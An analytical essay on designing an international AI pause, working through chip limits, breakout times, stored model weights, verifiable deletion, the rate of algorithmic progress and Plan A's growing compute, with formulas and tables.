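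Wear on the chips is a firmer reason for optimism. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, and their draft would track every new chip from the factory to a declared site. If that tracking worked, a covert project could not replace chips that failed. If its chips lasted five years and ran at 40 per cent utilisation, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform at most about 9.5 × 10^28 FLOP before they wore out. The project could not build a dangerous system that needed more than that, and after five years its hidden stock would no longer affect the guaranteed breakout time unless it had already produced a dangerous system. The most dangerous period would therefore be the first few years, when the hidden stock is largest and inspectors are still searching for it.

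## Stored model weights as a head start

The limit of 39,600 chips in the running example assumes that a violator trains the dangerous system from nothing. In practice, any government could start from a model that already exists. Its weights hold the results of months of computing, much as Iran's enriched uranium, which the 2015 deal capped at 300 kilograms, held the results of months of enrichment. A violator with such a model has less left to do, so an agreement has to allow it fewer chips. If H is the compute that the stored model saves, the limit becomes

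**N = (C − H) ÷ (p × u × (T − s))**

Suppose a stored model covers 80 per cent of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP, leaving 10^26. A country with 39,600 H100-equivalents would then finish in a fifth of a year instead of a full year. To restore a one-year breakout time, it would have to cut its stock to about 7,900.

| Head start | Breakout time with 39,600 chips | One-year limit (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
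| None | 12 months | 39,600 |
| 60% | 4.8 months | 15,800 |
| 80% | 2.4 months | 7,900 |
| 90% | 5 weeks | 4,000 |
| 95% | 18 days | 2,000 |

Stored weights also make hidden chips more dangerous. A hidden stock of 10,000 chips would need four years to train the system from nothing, but only nine and a half months starting from the 80 per cent model, so no limit on declared chips could guarantee a breakout time of one year.

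These percentages measure compute saved, and nobody knows them for any real model. A model that took 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train saves the full 80 per cent only if the violator can continue training it. If the dangerous system needs a larger or differently built network, the violator must repeat much of the training, and H could be far smaller. But an old model can also help to train a new one, because its answers make good training data. This technique, *distillation*, lets a company catch up with stronger rivals cheaply.

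### When the model does the research

Unlike uranium, a stored model can also speed up the work that remains. If it covers a share h of the distance and makes research a times as fast, a breakout that would take T₀ from nothing takes

**T = T₀ × (1 − h) ÷ a**

With T₀ at twelve months, h at 0.8 and a at 2, the breakout time falls to about five weeks. The gain is largest when the violator still has methods to invent. A country with only the final training run left gains much less, mainly from code that uses its chips more efficiently.

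If research is the bottleneck, the cut in chips also has to be larger. The next table uses the exponent e from the earlier calculation and again starts from a baseline where 39,600 chips give a breakout time of one year.

| Permitted model | e = 1 | e = 0.7 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39,600 | 39,600 | 39,600 |
| Covers 80% | 7,900 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Covers 80% and doubles research speed | 4,000 | 1,500 | 400 |

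Even this may be too generous, since a violator's research would speed up again with each better model it built. Suppose research speed doubles after each fifth of the way. The five stretches then take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 units of time. If all five take a year, a country holding the 80 per cent model is about 12 days from the end. The doubling is invented, but the example shows how much depends on the September essay's claim that progress accelerates.

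How much today's models speed up research is uncertain. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet automate the organisation. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, so the test is only weak evidence of how much the models would help a laboratory train new ones.

A model good enough to automate AI research would also weaken the case for relying on chip limits. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Such a model could improve algorithms quickly without a large training run. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, and the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored together have 1.28 terabytes of memory. One exempt cluster could therefore hold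 a model of that size, though a single copy would do research slowly.

### Trading weights for chips

Because weights and chips both affect the breakout time, negotiators can trade one for the other. In the September essay's example, trading OpenAI's GPT-6 with N chips for Anthropic's weaker Fable 5.0 with 2N chips would be roughly even. The factor of two is only an illustration, and the essay offers no measurements to support it.

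In the simple formula, a factor of two would be right if the weaker model left twice as much work to do, for example if it did 60 per cent of the work and the stronger one did 80 per cent. If research is the bottleneck and e is 0.5, a much smaller difference would be enough, because a stronger model that shortened the breakout time by 30 per cent would halve the number of chips a country could have.

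The trade becomes more attractive as C, the compute that the dangerous system requires, increases. In the running example, replacing the 80 per cent model with the 60 per cent one lets a country keep 7,900 more chips, a tiny number compared with the 14.4 million in the United States at the end of 2025. If C were 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the same replacement would raise the limit from about 3.2 million chips to 6.3 million, and a government might well delete a model to keep 3 million more chips.

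The essay's author would delete the strongest models, including at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, and calls this a gut instinct. The author doubts that GPT-6 could carry out full self-improvement but expects it to bring that capability much closer. The author thinks permitting GPT-6 would be workable but would leave less room for error. Deleting the models would also hold back companies that distil them, and the author thinks Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation.

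Conversely, if someone released a model above the permitted level, the essay's proposal would reduce the number of chips that any one holder may keep. In the running example, a release that moved everyone from 60 to 80 per cent of the way would halve every country's limit, even for countries that had no part in the release. Removing the excess chips would take time, and until they were gone, the guaranteed warning would be six months instead of twelve.

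### The floor set by open models

Even if private weights are deleted, a violator can still start from the best model that anyone can download. The best downloadable models have improved since the essay appeared. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

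The essay's proposal includes destroying Fable 5.1. Since 4 November, anyone has been able to download a model with about the same score, so judged by that score, destroying Fable 5.1 would no longer set a violator back. The list of models to destroy would now have to include newer ones such as Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index in December.

The gap varies by skill. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months for general ability in the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months in July, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this has broadly held. None of these figures specifically measures AI research or biology, the skills that matter most for the warning period.

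In September, the essay's author estimated that open models were six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Raschka estimates that the gap was about three months in December, although companies may have private models that are further ahead.

The 93 days is also not a direct measure of warning time, because the industry made that progress with millions of chips and a violator under a strict limit would have far fewer. If e is 0.5 and the violator has a hundredth of the industry's research chips, the same progress would take ten times as long, or about two and a half years. It would probably take less, because the violator would be repeating known methods. Even so, deleting weights delays a violator much longer when chips are scarce, provided that no copy survives.

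### Proving that no copy survives

A company can delete a model in front of inspectors and still have another copy, whereas Iran could not keep uranium that it shipped to Russia. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive, which would hold two copies of a model the size of the top open ones.

Ordinary training also leaves copies behind. Barnett explains that developers run many instances of the weights on different chips and save *checkpoints*, snapshots of the unfinished model, throughout the process. Even complete, tamper-proof logs could not prove that every copy was deleted, because someone might have recovered the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use. This would be easier for the developer than for an outside spy. Barnett considers verifiable deletion an unsolved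 problem and concludes that governments should stop dangerous models from being trained at all, though this would not address models that already exist.

Inspectors could still make cheating riskier. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. They would have a good chance of noticing a plan that involved many employees, but one engineer with a copy of the weights on a drive would be much harder to catch. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that interviews and whistleblowers are unlikely to be reliable ways to detect a model being run on a small scale, because so few people need to know about it.

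A negotiator who wants a guarantee therefore has to assume that a copy survives. In the running example, a country that deletes its 80 per cent model without verification must still stay below 7,900 chips, the same limit as if it had kept the model. Deletion may still be worthwhile, because it keeps the model from thieves and from companies acting without their government's help, and because anyone later caught using the model would have no innocent explanation.

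### Deleting, sealing or keeping the weights

Governments that do not want to destroy a model could store it under joint control. In a simple version, they would encrypt the weights and split the key so that neither the United States nor China could decrypt them alone. The Iran deal similarly kept surplus centrifuges in monitored storage.

Some published ideas would let people use a locked model without taking its weights elsewhere. Baker and colleagues mention encrypting weights so that only monitored chips can decrypt them, which might let inspectors know of every use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests securing a data centre well enough that weights cannot leave it, then watching it closely. The paper also describes limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast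 internal links but an external link only wide enough for text, so it could answer questions but not efficiently join a large training run. Much of this technology still needs development and testing against determined governments.

Sealing has the same weakness as deletion, because locking one copy does not show that no others exist. The next table compares the options when the closed model covers 80 per cent of the distance and the best open model covers 60 per cent.

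| What happens to the closed model | One-year limit if no secret copy exists | One-year limit if one might | Who may use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 15,800 | 7,900 | Nobody |
| Sealed under joint control | 15,800 | 7,900 | Users both governments approve |
| Left in place | 7,900 | 7,900 | Anyone, as far as the chips allow |

The first column assumes that the seal holds. If the host country could break it quickly, sealing would give no more protection than leaving the model in place.

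If a country keeps the weights and cuts its chips instead, inspectors only need to count chips, though even that is hard. But people would then have a strong model and few chips to run it on. Under the earlier assumptions about chatbot use, 7,900 chips could serve a model with 100 billion active parameters to about 34 million people. If the weaker model were a tenth of the size, 15,800 chips could serve it to about 680 million. Strict chip limits might therefore take the strong model away from most of its users even if nobody deleted it.

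Scher and colleagues choose a looser form of this option. Their draft leaves existing models in use, limits further training to 10^23 FLOP, and does not cap chips in monitored data centres. They acknowledge that a model able to automate much of AI research would also require controls on running models, which would be more invasive.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists other ways to make a copied file less useful. Developers could build models that run only on particular hardware or that resist further training towards dangerous abilities. If such protection worked, a stolen copy would be a smaller head start, but the protection would not affect ordinary weights that people have already downloaded.

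### The case against deletion

The most obvious drawback is that people would lose services they rely on. Barnett expects this dependence to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, making restraint politically harder. For that reason, he would ideally let people keep using existing models. A government might find it harder to keep the agreement if it asked citizens to give up a familiar service than if it only held back the next version.

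Deletion could also slow the research that would make it safe to end a pause. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting their halt might include years of success in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers could study weaker models, and AISI counts some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open models. But a method that works on a weaker model may fail on a stronger one, and researchers would need a stronger model to find out. Sealed storage could keep such a model available to approved researchers.

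Deleting a model by mistake would be hard to undo. If governments later decided that the model had been safe, they would have to make an exception to rebuild it under a rule like the MIRI draft's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. If the model had been sealed and stored instead, they would only have to agree to unseal it.

Deleting stored models would also hurt defenders more than attackers. AISI found that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three simulated networks built to test hacking, and nobody can recall Kimi's weights or stop users from removing its safeguards. If governments destroyed the stronger closed models, criminals could keep using the open ones, while the people defending hospitals and power grids would lose better tools. This is a good reason to keep some strong models for defence, but the same models might help a violator's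 researchers, so the agreement's chip limits would have to account for them.

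## How the limits must fall as algorithms improve

A limit of 39,600 chips gives a year's warning only with the training methods known when negotiators calculate it. C, the compute needed to train a dangerous system, falls whenever someone finds a more efficient training method, so a country's limit must also fall to keep the same warning time.

In March 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. Governments would lower it as training became more efficient. Miotti put the idea into treaty language later that year. His draft calls for yearly reviews of the thresholds, on the grounds that dangerous systems will need less compute as algorithms improve and people discover such things as new prompting techniques. Once states had created an international agency, it would adjust the thresholds. The MIRI draft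 would let its technical body change both the training thresholds and how large a cluster can be without being monitored.

The September essay adds a rule for leaks. In its example, the strongest permitted model, "Model 8", is 20 per cent more powerful than "Model 7". Someone then leaks a method that makes algorithms 20 per cent more efficient. The essay argues that the authority should strongly consider destroying Model 8 and moving the permitted level back to Model 7.

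That example treats a 20 per cent gain in efficiency as a 20 per cent gain in capability. The author calls it a toy example and knows the two differ, but the difference affects the remedy. A method that is 20 per cent more efficient reduces the compute needed for a given result by a sixth. In the running example, it would shorten the breakout time from twelve months to ten, and giving up a sixth of the chips would restore the twelve months. If Model 8 covered 80 per cent of the distance and Model 7 covered 60, destroying Model 8 would double the breakout time, which is far more than needed to offset the leak.

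### The schedule

Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of *a* each year. The limit then has to fall by the same factor:

**limit after t years = limit today ÷ a^t**

The table applies this to the one-year limit, in H100-equivalents. All four rates are assumptions. The first three are close to estimates discussed below, and the fourth is there to show the effect of very fast progress.

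| | a = 1.2 | a = 1.9 | a = 3 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 39,600 | 39,600 | 39,600 | 39,600 |
| After 1 year | 33,000 | 20,800 | 13,200 | 4,000 |
| After 3 years | 22,900 | 5,800 | 1,500 | 40 |
| After 5 years | 15,900 | 1,600 | 160 | Less than 1 |
| Time until the limit is 16 | 43 years | 12 years | 7 years | 3½ years |

The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen chips unmonitored. Once a country's whole limit has fallen to sixteen chips, a single exempt cluster could build the dangerous system in a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, one H100 could do the same two and a half years later. Scher and colleagues write of their own cluster limit that ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous if efficiency keeps tripling, and they doubt that monitoring those computers would be feasible or desirable.

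Limits on training runs also become less effective as algorithms improve. With efficiency tripling every year, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the largest that the MIRI draft allows, would in less than six years match what a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP achieves today.

Hidden chips make the schedule much tighter, because the hidden stock does not shrink when the limit does. If a country had 10,000 hidden chips and efficiency tripled each year, the total limit would fall to 10,000 in fifteen months. After that, no limit on declared chips, even zero, would guarantee the minimum breakout time.

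### Progress during the breakout

The schedule assumes that algorithms stop improving once a violation begins. If they keep improving, each operation late in the run achieves more than an early one, and the violator finishes sooner. Adding up that growing output over the warning period gives

**N = C × g ÷ (p × u × (e^(gT) − 1))**

Here g is the natural logarithm of *a*, T is the warning period in years, and p is one chip's peak output in a year, about 3.16 × 10^22 FLOP. The *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the research exponent used earlier.

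| Warning period | No progress | a = 1.2 | a = 3 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39,600 | 36,100 | 21,800 | 10,100 |
| 3 years | 13,200 | 9,900 | 1,700 | 90 |

Algorithmic progress during the breakout means that long warning periods require much lower limits. Extending the warning from one year to three would mean keeping a third of the chips if algorithms didn't improve during the breakout, but only about a thirteenth if efficiency triples each year. These limits also apply only on the first day, and the three-year limit of 1,700 would fall to 16 in a little over four years.

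The formula assumes that the violator gets every improvement and can adopt it in the middle of a run without losing earlier work. Real projects might have to start again. If a violator had to finish with the method it started with, its best plan over three years would be to wait about two years for better methods and then train for eleven months. The three-year limit would then be about 4,400 chips instead of 1,700, still only a third of what it would be if algorithms did not improve. The one-year limit would hardly differ from 39,600, because one year is too short for waiting to help.

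### How fast algorithms have improved

The threefold rate, which Scher and colleagues use for their own calculation, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues and describes language models up to that point. Ho and colleagues also found that progress sometimes comes in jumps. They credit the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction in compute, or about two years of ordinary progress at once. A jump of that size would cut the one-year limit from 39,600 chips to 5,500. Until a country had given up the excess chips, its breakout time would be about seven weeks.

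Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains from better data and better models. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Better data alone would account for about 1.5-fold a year and better models alone for about 1.2-fold.

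Those rates may be too low for the largest companies, which keep their best methods secret. The largest experiment also used only 10^19 FLOP, a fifty-millionth of the compute in the running example, and some improvements may help large runs much more than small ones. It is unsettled how much of the progress comes from such improvements. In a discussion of Plan A between the AI Futures Project and its readers, one participant put the share at about 90 per cent but gave no source.

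If that figure is roughly right, consumer computers would become dangerous much more slowly than the threefold schedule implies, because they can only do small runs, which would miss most of the gains. The effect on a national limit would be smaller, since a country with a few thousand chips can still complete a very large run over a year. But someone must first discover the improvements that help large runs, which probably requires large test runs that a pause would forbid.

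The newest evidence comes from figures OpenAI published in November 2026 on its models' *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

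This does not show that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more chips or more data, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate these causes. Converting loss directly into compute can also give badly wrong results. If larger runs and better algorithms together had been worth a 15-fold increase in compute each year before 2026, and equal drops in loss always took equal multiples of compute, the later rate would imply about a 200-million-fold increase each year. That is absurd, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

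The 15-fold growth is the most likely cause. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and solved the problem around March 2026. On this account, OpenAI then put two years of accumulated research into one model and could also use chips it couldn't use before. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the best explanation so far.

 

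Even if gw is right, the limits would have had to fall abruptly. If two years of progress, at threefold a year, arrives in a single model, the limit is then nine times too high, and a year's warning shrinks to about six weeks.

Other measures give different results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted competing trend lines to four measures of capability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, caused the acceleration, so much of that gain came after pretraining. OpenAI's loss figures break from their earlier trend in 2026, but two general capability indexes do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.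 Negotiators would need to agree on what to measure before they could agree on a single value of *a*.

### What a ban on research would leave

The limit would fall more slowly if fewer people were looking for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Their technical body would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research, which could not. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

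This is less hopeless than it sounds because relatively few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. They admit that a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary hardware would be much harder to find.

Patel and Han's results suggest that a ban would have to cover data too. If it stopped improvements in models but not in data, efficiency could still grow by about half each year, and the one-year limit would fall to 16 chips in 19 years. The MIRI draft does regulate selecting and generating training data. That part could be difficult to enforce, because many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI routinely filter large collections of text.

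A shortage of chips would slow research even without a ban. If the research exponent from earlier is 0.5, cutting the chips available for experiments a hundredfold makes research ten times slower. Tripling efficiency would then take ten years instead of one, a gain of about 12 per cent a year. With an exponent of 0.7, it would take 25 years. Both rates are slower than the slowest rate in the schedule, so if the first cuts are deep, later ones could be much smaller.

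Nobody knows whether the exponent holds after such a large cut, and some useful research needs very few chips. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. They submitted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. The MIRI draft would exempt clusters up to twice that size. Some of the contest's tricks may not work on large models, but a ban that relied only on the chip shortage would not affect this kind of work.

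Participants in the Plan A discussion disagreed about what to restrict. One reader wanted penalties for publishing advances in AI, arguing that researchers had built the field by giving their insights away, including in the paper that introduced the transformer. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another participant preferred to heavily restrict the supply of chips and let research continue at the slower pace that would result, which they thought might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

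Secrecy also makes a falling limit harder to set. Inspectors can see each improvement in open research as it arrives, but they cannot see an illegally developed method until it leaks or a violator uses it. The September essay predicts that a ban would stop most research but not all of it, so the limit would need a margin for methods that inspectors do not know about. If a violator might secretly have a method twice as efficient as the best public one, the limit has to be half what it would be for the public method alone.

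### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on compute goes out of date as algorithms improve because it restricts the resources used to train a model, whereas a limit on the model's performance would not. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies compare their models by *perplexity*, which is the constant *e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among five equally likely options. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees training mainly as a way to build a good compressor of data, and thinks progress in compression is the key to understanding advances in AI.

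Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a plan for companies to pace themselves. Each company would promise not to pass a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. The plan includes no warning period and no national limits on chips.

Measuring a model's loss could help with a falling limit. A more efficient method produces a lower loss from the same compute, so a threshold set by loss can stay fixed while the compute needed to reach it falls. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who for this reason prefers perplexity, which is calculated from loss, to compute alone, but is not sure it is the right measure. However, a model's loss shows only how far a country's AI has already advanced, and how quickly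 it could advance further still depends on the country's chips.

Inspectors could therefore use loss to decide how fast the chip limit should fall. Every few months they might train a reference model with a fixed amount of compute and the best methods they knew, then test it on the same secret text. They could then estimate *a* by comparing its loss with that of models trained with older methods and more compute. A reference run of 10^22 FLOP would take 16 H100s about 18 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Such a run would miss improvements that appear only in larger runs, and a government that wanted to keep its chips would have reason to withhold its best methods.

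Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Inspectors who looked only at loss would have recorded almost no progress between the two models.

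A limit on loss might also change what companies work on. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that they would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and would use the wait to find better training methods. In a pause, better training methods would be the more serious problem, because a country could stay at the permitted loss for years while the compute it needed to go further kept falling.

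Loss can still help measure pretraining, but these objections are good reasons not to rely on it alone. Testing finished models would cover more of the later stages. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could test models from declared runs to see what a given amount of compute now achieves, and check whether new prompting methods had made old models more capable. Epoch AI already uses a statistical method to separate the gains due to better software from those due to more compute. This method requires data on how much compute each model took. Companies increasingly keep that information secret, but an agreement could require them to disclose it.

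### Who lowers the limit

AI rules written so far leave threshold revisions to a regulator. Scholefield and colleagues list the EU's AI Office, the US Secretary of Commerce under President Biden's executive order on AI, and a state agency under a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. They also cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who think thresholds may need revising as often as every couple of months.

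The interval between reviews matters a great deal if efficiency triples each year. Suppose each review resets the limit to give exactly twelve months' warning at that day's efficiency. With reviews every two months, the warning would shrink to ten months before the next review. With yearly reviews, as in Miotti's treaty, it would shrink to four months, and with reviews every three years, to about 13 days. Negotiators could avoid this loss of warning by setting each limit for the efficiency they expect at the end of the interval, but with yearly reviews that would mean starting at 13,200 chips instead of 39,600. More frequent reviews would let countries keep more chips for longer.

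The MIRI draft calls for general review conferences every three years, which would be far too slow at that rate, but it has a faster procedure for emergencies. The head of the technical body could lower the thresholds or the cluster limit immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would expire after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could restore the old limit by withholding approval.

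Both countries might have reasons to resist cuts to the limit. Each cut would take chips from a country that had broken no rule, because of a discovery that someone else might have made. The country with more to lose could dispute the measurement of algorithmic progress, and inspectors might be unable to prove their case if that meant publishing a dangerous method. As precedents for giving up equipment, Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which made the United States and the Soviet Union each retire more than 4,000 warheads. But those governments knew the final numbers when they signed, while a government that accepts a falling limit does not know how few chips it will have in ten years.

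Slower algorithmic progress would make the cuts easier to accept. If chips last five years and a country's chips are of evenly spread ages, about a fifth wear out each year. At *a* = 1.2, the country could meet the first few years' cuts by not replacing worn-out chips. At *a* = 3, it would have to remove two-thirds of its chips in the first year, most of them still working. Better algorithms would restore some of the lost service, because they also let people run a model of a given quality on fewer chips. If efficiency improved as quickly for running models as for training them, users would notice little change, though that is not guaranteed.

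An automatic schedule would change the effect of a veto. Under case-by-case review, either government can keep the limit high by refusing to lower it. If the treaty lowers the limit every quarter by default, it keeps falling unless both governments agree to stop it, so a government that wants to keep its chips has to persuade the other. Finke discusses a similar choice between a fixed date and an expert council for loosening an agreement. A fixed date is easy to verify but may not match the real risk. An expert council could judge the risk better, but governments might reject its conclusions as a loss of sovereignty.

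Overestimating algorithmic progress is safer than underestimating it. If a treaty assumed threefold progress and the real rate was 1.2, after three years a country would have 1,500 chips when 22,900 would have been safe. That would be a serious and unnecessary loss, but the governments could agree to raise the limit. If the treaty assumed 1.2 and the real rate was threefold, the country would have 22,900 chips, and the promised year of warning would have shrunk to about three weeks. It therefore seems better to start with a fast automatic schedule and let both governments slow it together when measurements justify it. Sudden jumps in progress would still require emergency cuts, which should stay in force until both governments agree to lift them.

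## Agreements that let computing power grow during a pause

Plan A lets stocks of chips grow during the pause. The deal comes in 2029, shortly before AI research would have become automated. From about 2030, the United States and China hold back progress in software while the world goes on building data centres. According to one of the scenario's supplements, quoted by Forethought, computing power is planned to grow about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, then by 26 to 100 per cent a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) from 2034 to 2040.

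In *Introducing Plan A*, AI keeps improving in the meantime, under a common ceiling on capability that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, with AIs about as good as the best human experts, and put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040. By then the world has roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2030, far too much for any limit on chips to guarantee months of warning. So the plan relies on each side being able to destroy the other's chips quickly.

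### Why hold back software and let chips grow

One reason is that AI capability may be easier to oversee when it comes from more chips rather than cleverer designs. A developer with plenty of chips can run a very large model that writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, while one short of chips has to look for alternatives, which might mean a smaller model that reasons in *neuralese*, strings of numbers nobody can read. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan who wrote the Forethought essay, agrees that this matters a great deal but adds that researchers will eventually have to learn to align models that reason in neuralese.

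The other technical reason is that hidden projects can copy algorithms but not data centres, so their share of the world's computing power shrinks as the legal stock grows. The median hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be just under 1 per cent of the world's computing power at the start of the deal, but less than 0.01 per cent after the legal stock had grown a hundredfold.

There is also a political reason to let computing power grow. *Introducing Plan A* points out that arms control agreements tend not to last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. An agreement that withheld AI's benefits for fifty years would probably collapse before anyone had used the time well. Under Plan A, people get better AI every year, and a billion chatbot users don't have to share a few thousand chips.

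All this depends on slowing software progress. Companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and a consortium of governments decides which ones are too dangerous to use. In one episode of the scenario, quoted in a critic's exchange with the AI Futures Project, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both countries agree to a ban.

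It is doubtful that regulators could do this year after year. One participant in a discussion with the AI Futures Project imagined a small agency that receives complaints about dozens of models and cannot tell which improvements matter. By the time it has asked another country for details, several companies have copied the method. The participant thought regulators would slow algorithmic progress by no more than a factor of two, and trusted governments far more to control physical objects such as chips. Another participant quoted Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, conceding in a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation because publishing research would not be enough.

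### How fast a breakdown would be

Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. In his analogy, a city stops a fire outside its gates, then builds huge wooden structures to help study it. If the fire ever gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have before.

His arithmetic uses the AI Futures Project's estimate, described earlier, that an intelligence explosion runs five times as fast for every tenfold increase in computing power. By 2033 the world has about 100 times as much computing power as in 2030, or two tenfold increases, so the explosion runs 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. By 2040 it has 10,000 times as much, and the explosion runs about 600 times as fast. The table applies these speedups to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. For illustration, the last column uses the lower research exponent of 0.5, under which ten times the computing power makes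 research only about three times as fast.

| Start of year | Computing power (2030 = 1) | Speed on the group's estimate | What a year becomes | The same, with an exponent of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2034 | 500 | 80 | 5 days | 16 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 600 | 14 hours | 4 days |

Most of the warning time is gone by 2034, when the rapid growth ends. If the stock of computing power then grows by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, the warning time in 2040 would be just under two days. At 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, it would be about six hours.

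The banned algorithms would shorten these times further. Companies publish them, so a government that left the deal could start using all of them almost immediately. If together they were worth another tenfold increase in computing power, and the same rule applied, the two weeks in 2033 would become three days. Davidson also expects more companies and countries to gain enough chips for a fast breakout as the decade goes on, so inspectors would have to watch more potential violators with less time to catch each one.

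A reader of the Forethought essay objected that some research steps take a fixed amount of time, however many chips a project has. If each experiment takes a week and depends on the one before, ten experiments take ten weeks. If steps that chips cannot speed up make up a tenth of the original year, the breakout takes at least five weeks, even in 2040. If they make up only 2 per cent, it takes about eight days. Nobody knows the share, and the AIs doing the research might find ways around some of the waiting. Still, going from a year to a day means extrapolating an uncertain estimate across four orders of magnitude, and "days or weeks" seems a safer conclusion than "hours".

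In 80,000 Hours' July 2026 podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project acknowledges that if the deal failed, countries would race with 10 or perhaps 100 times the computing power they would otherwise have had. By the same rule, they would go five to 25 times as fast. Davidson's larger figure assumes that the deal lasts until 2040 and then fails.

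How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, the extra chips could create the danger that the deal was meant to avoid.

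### Destroying chips in place of a long warning

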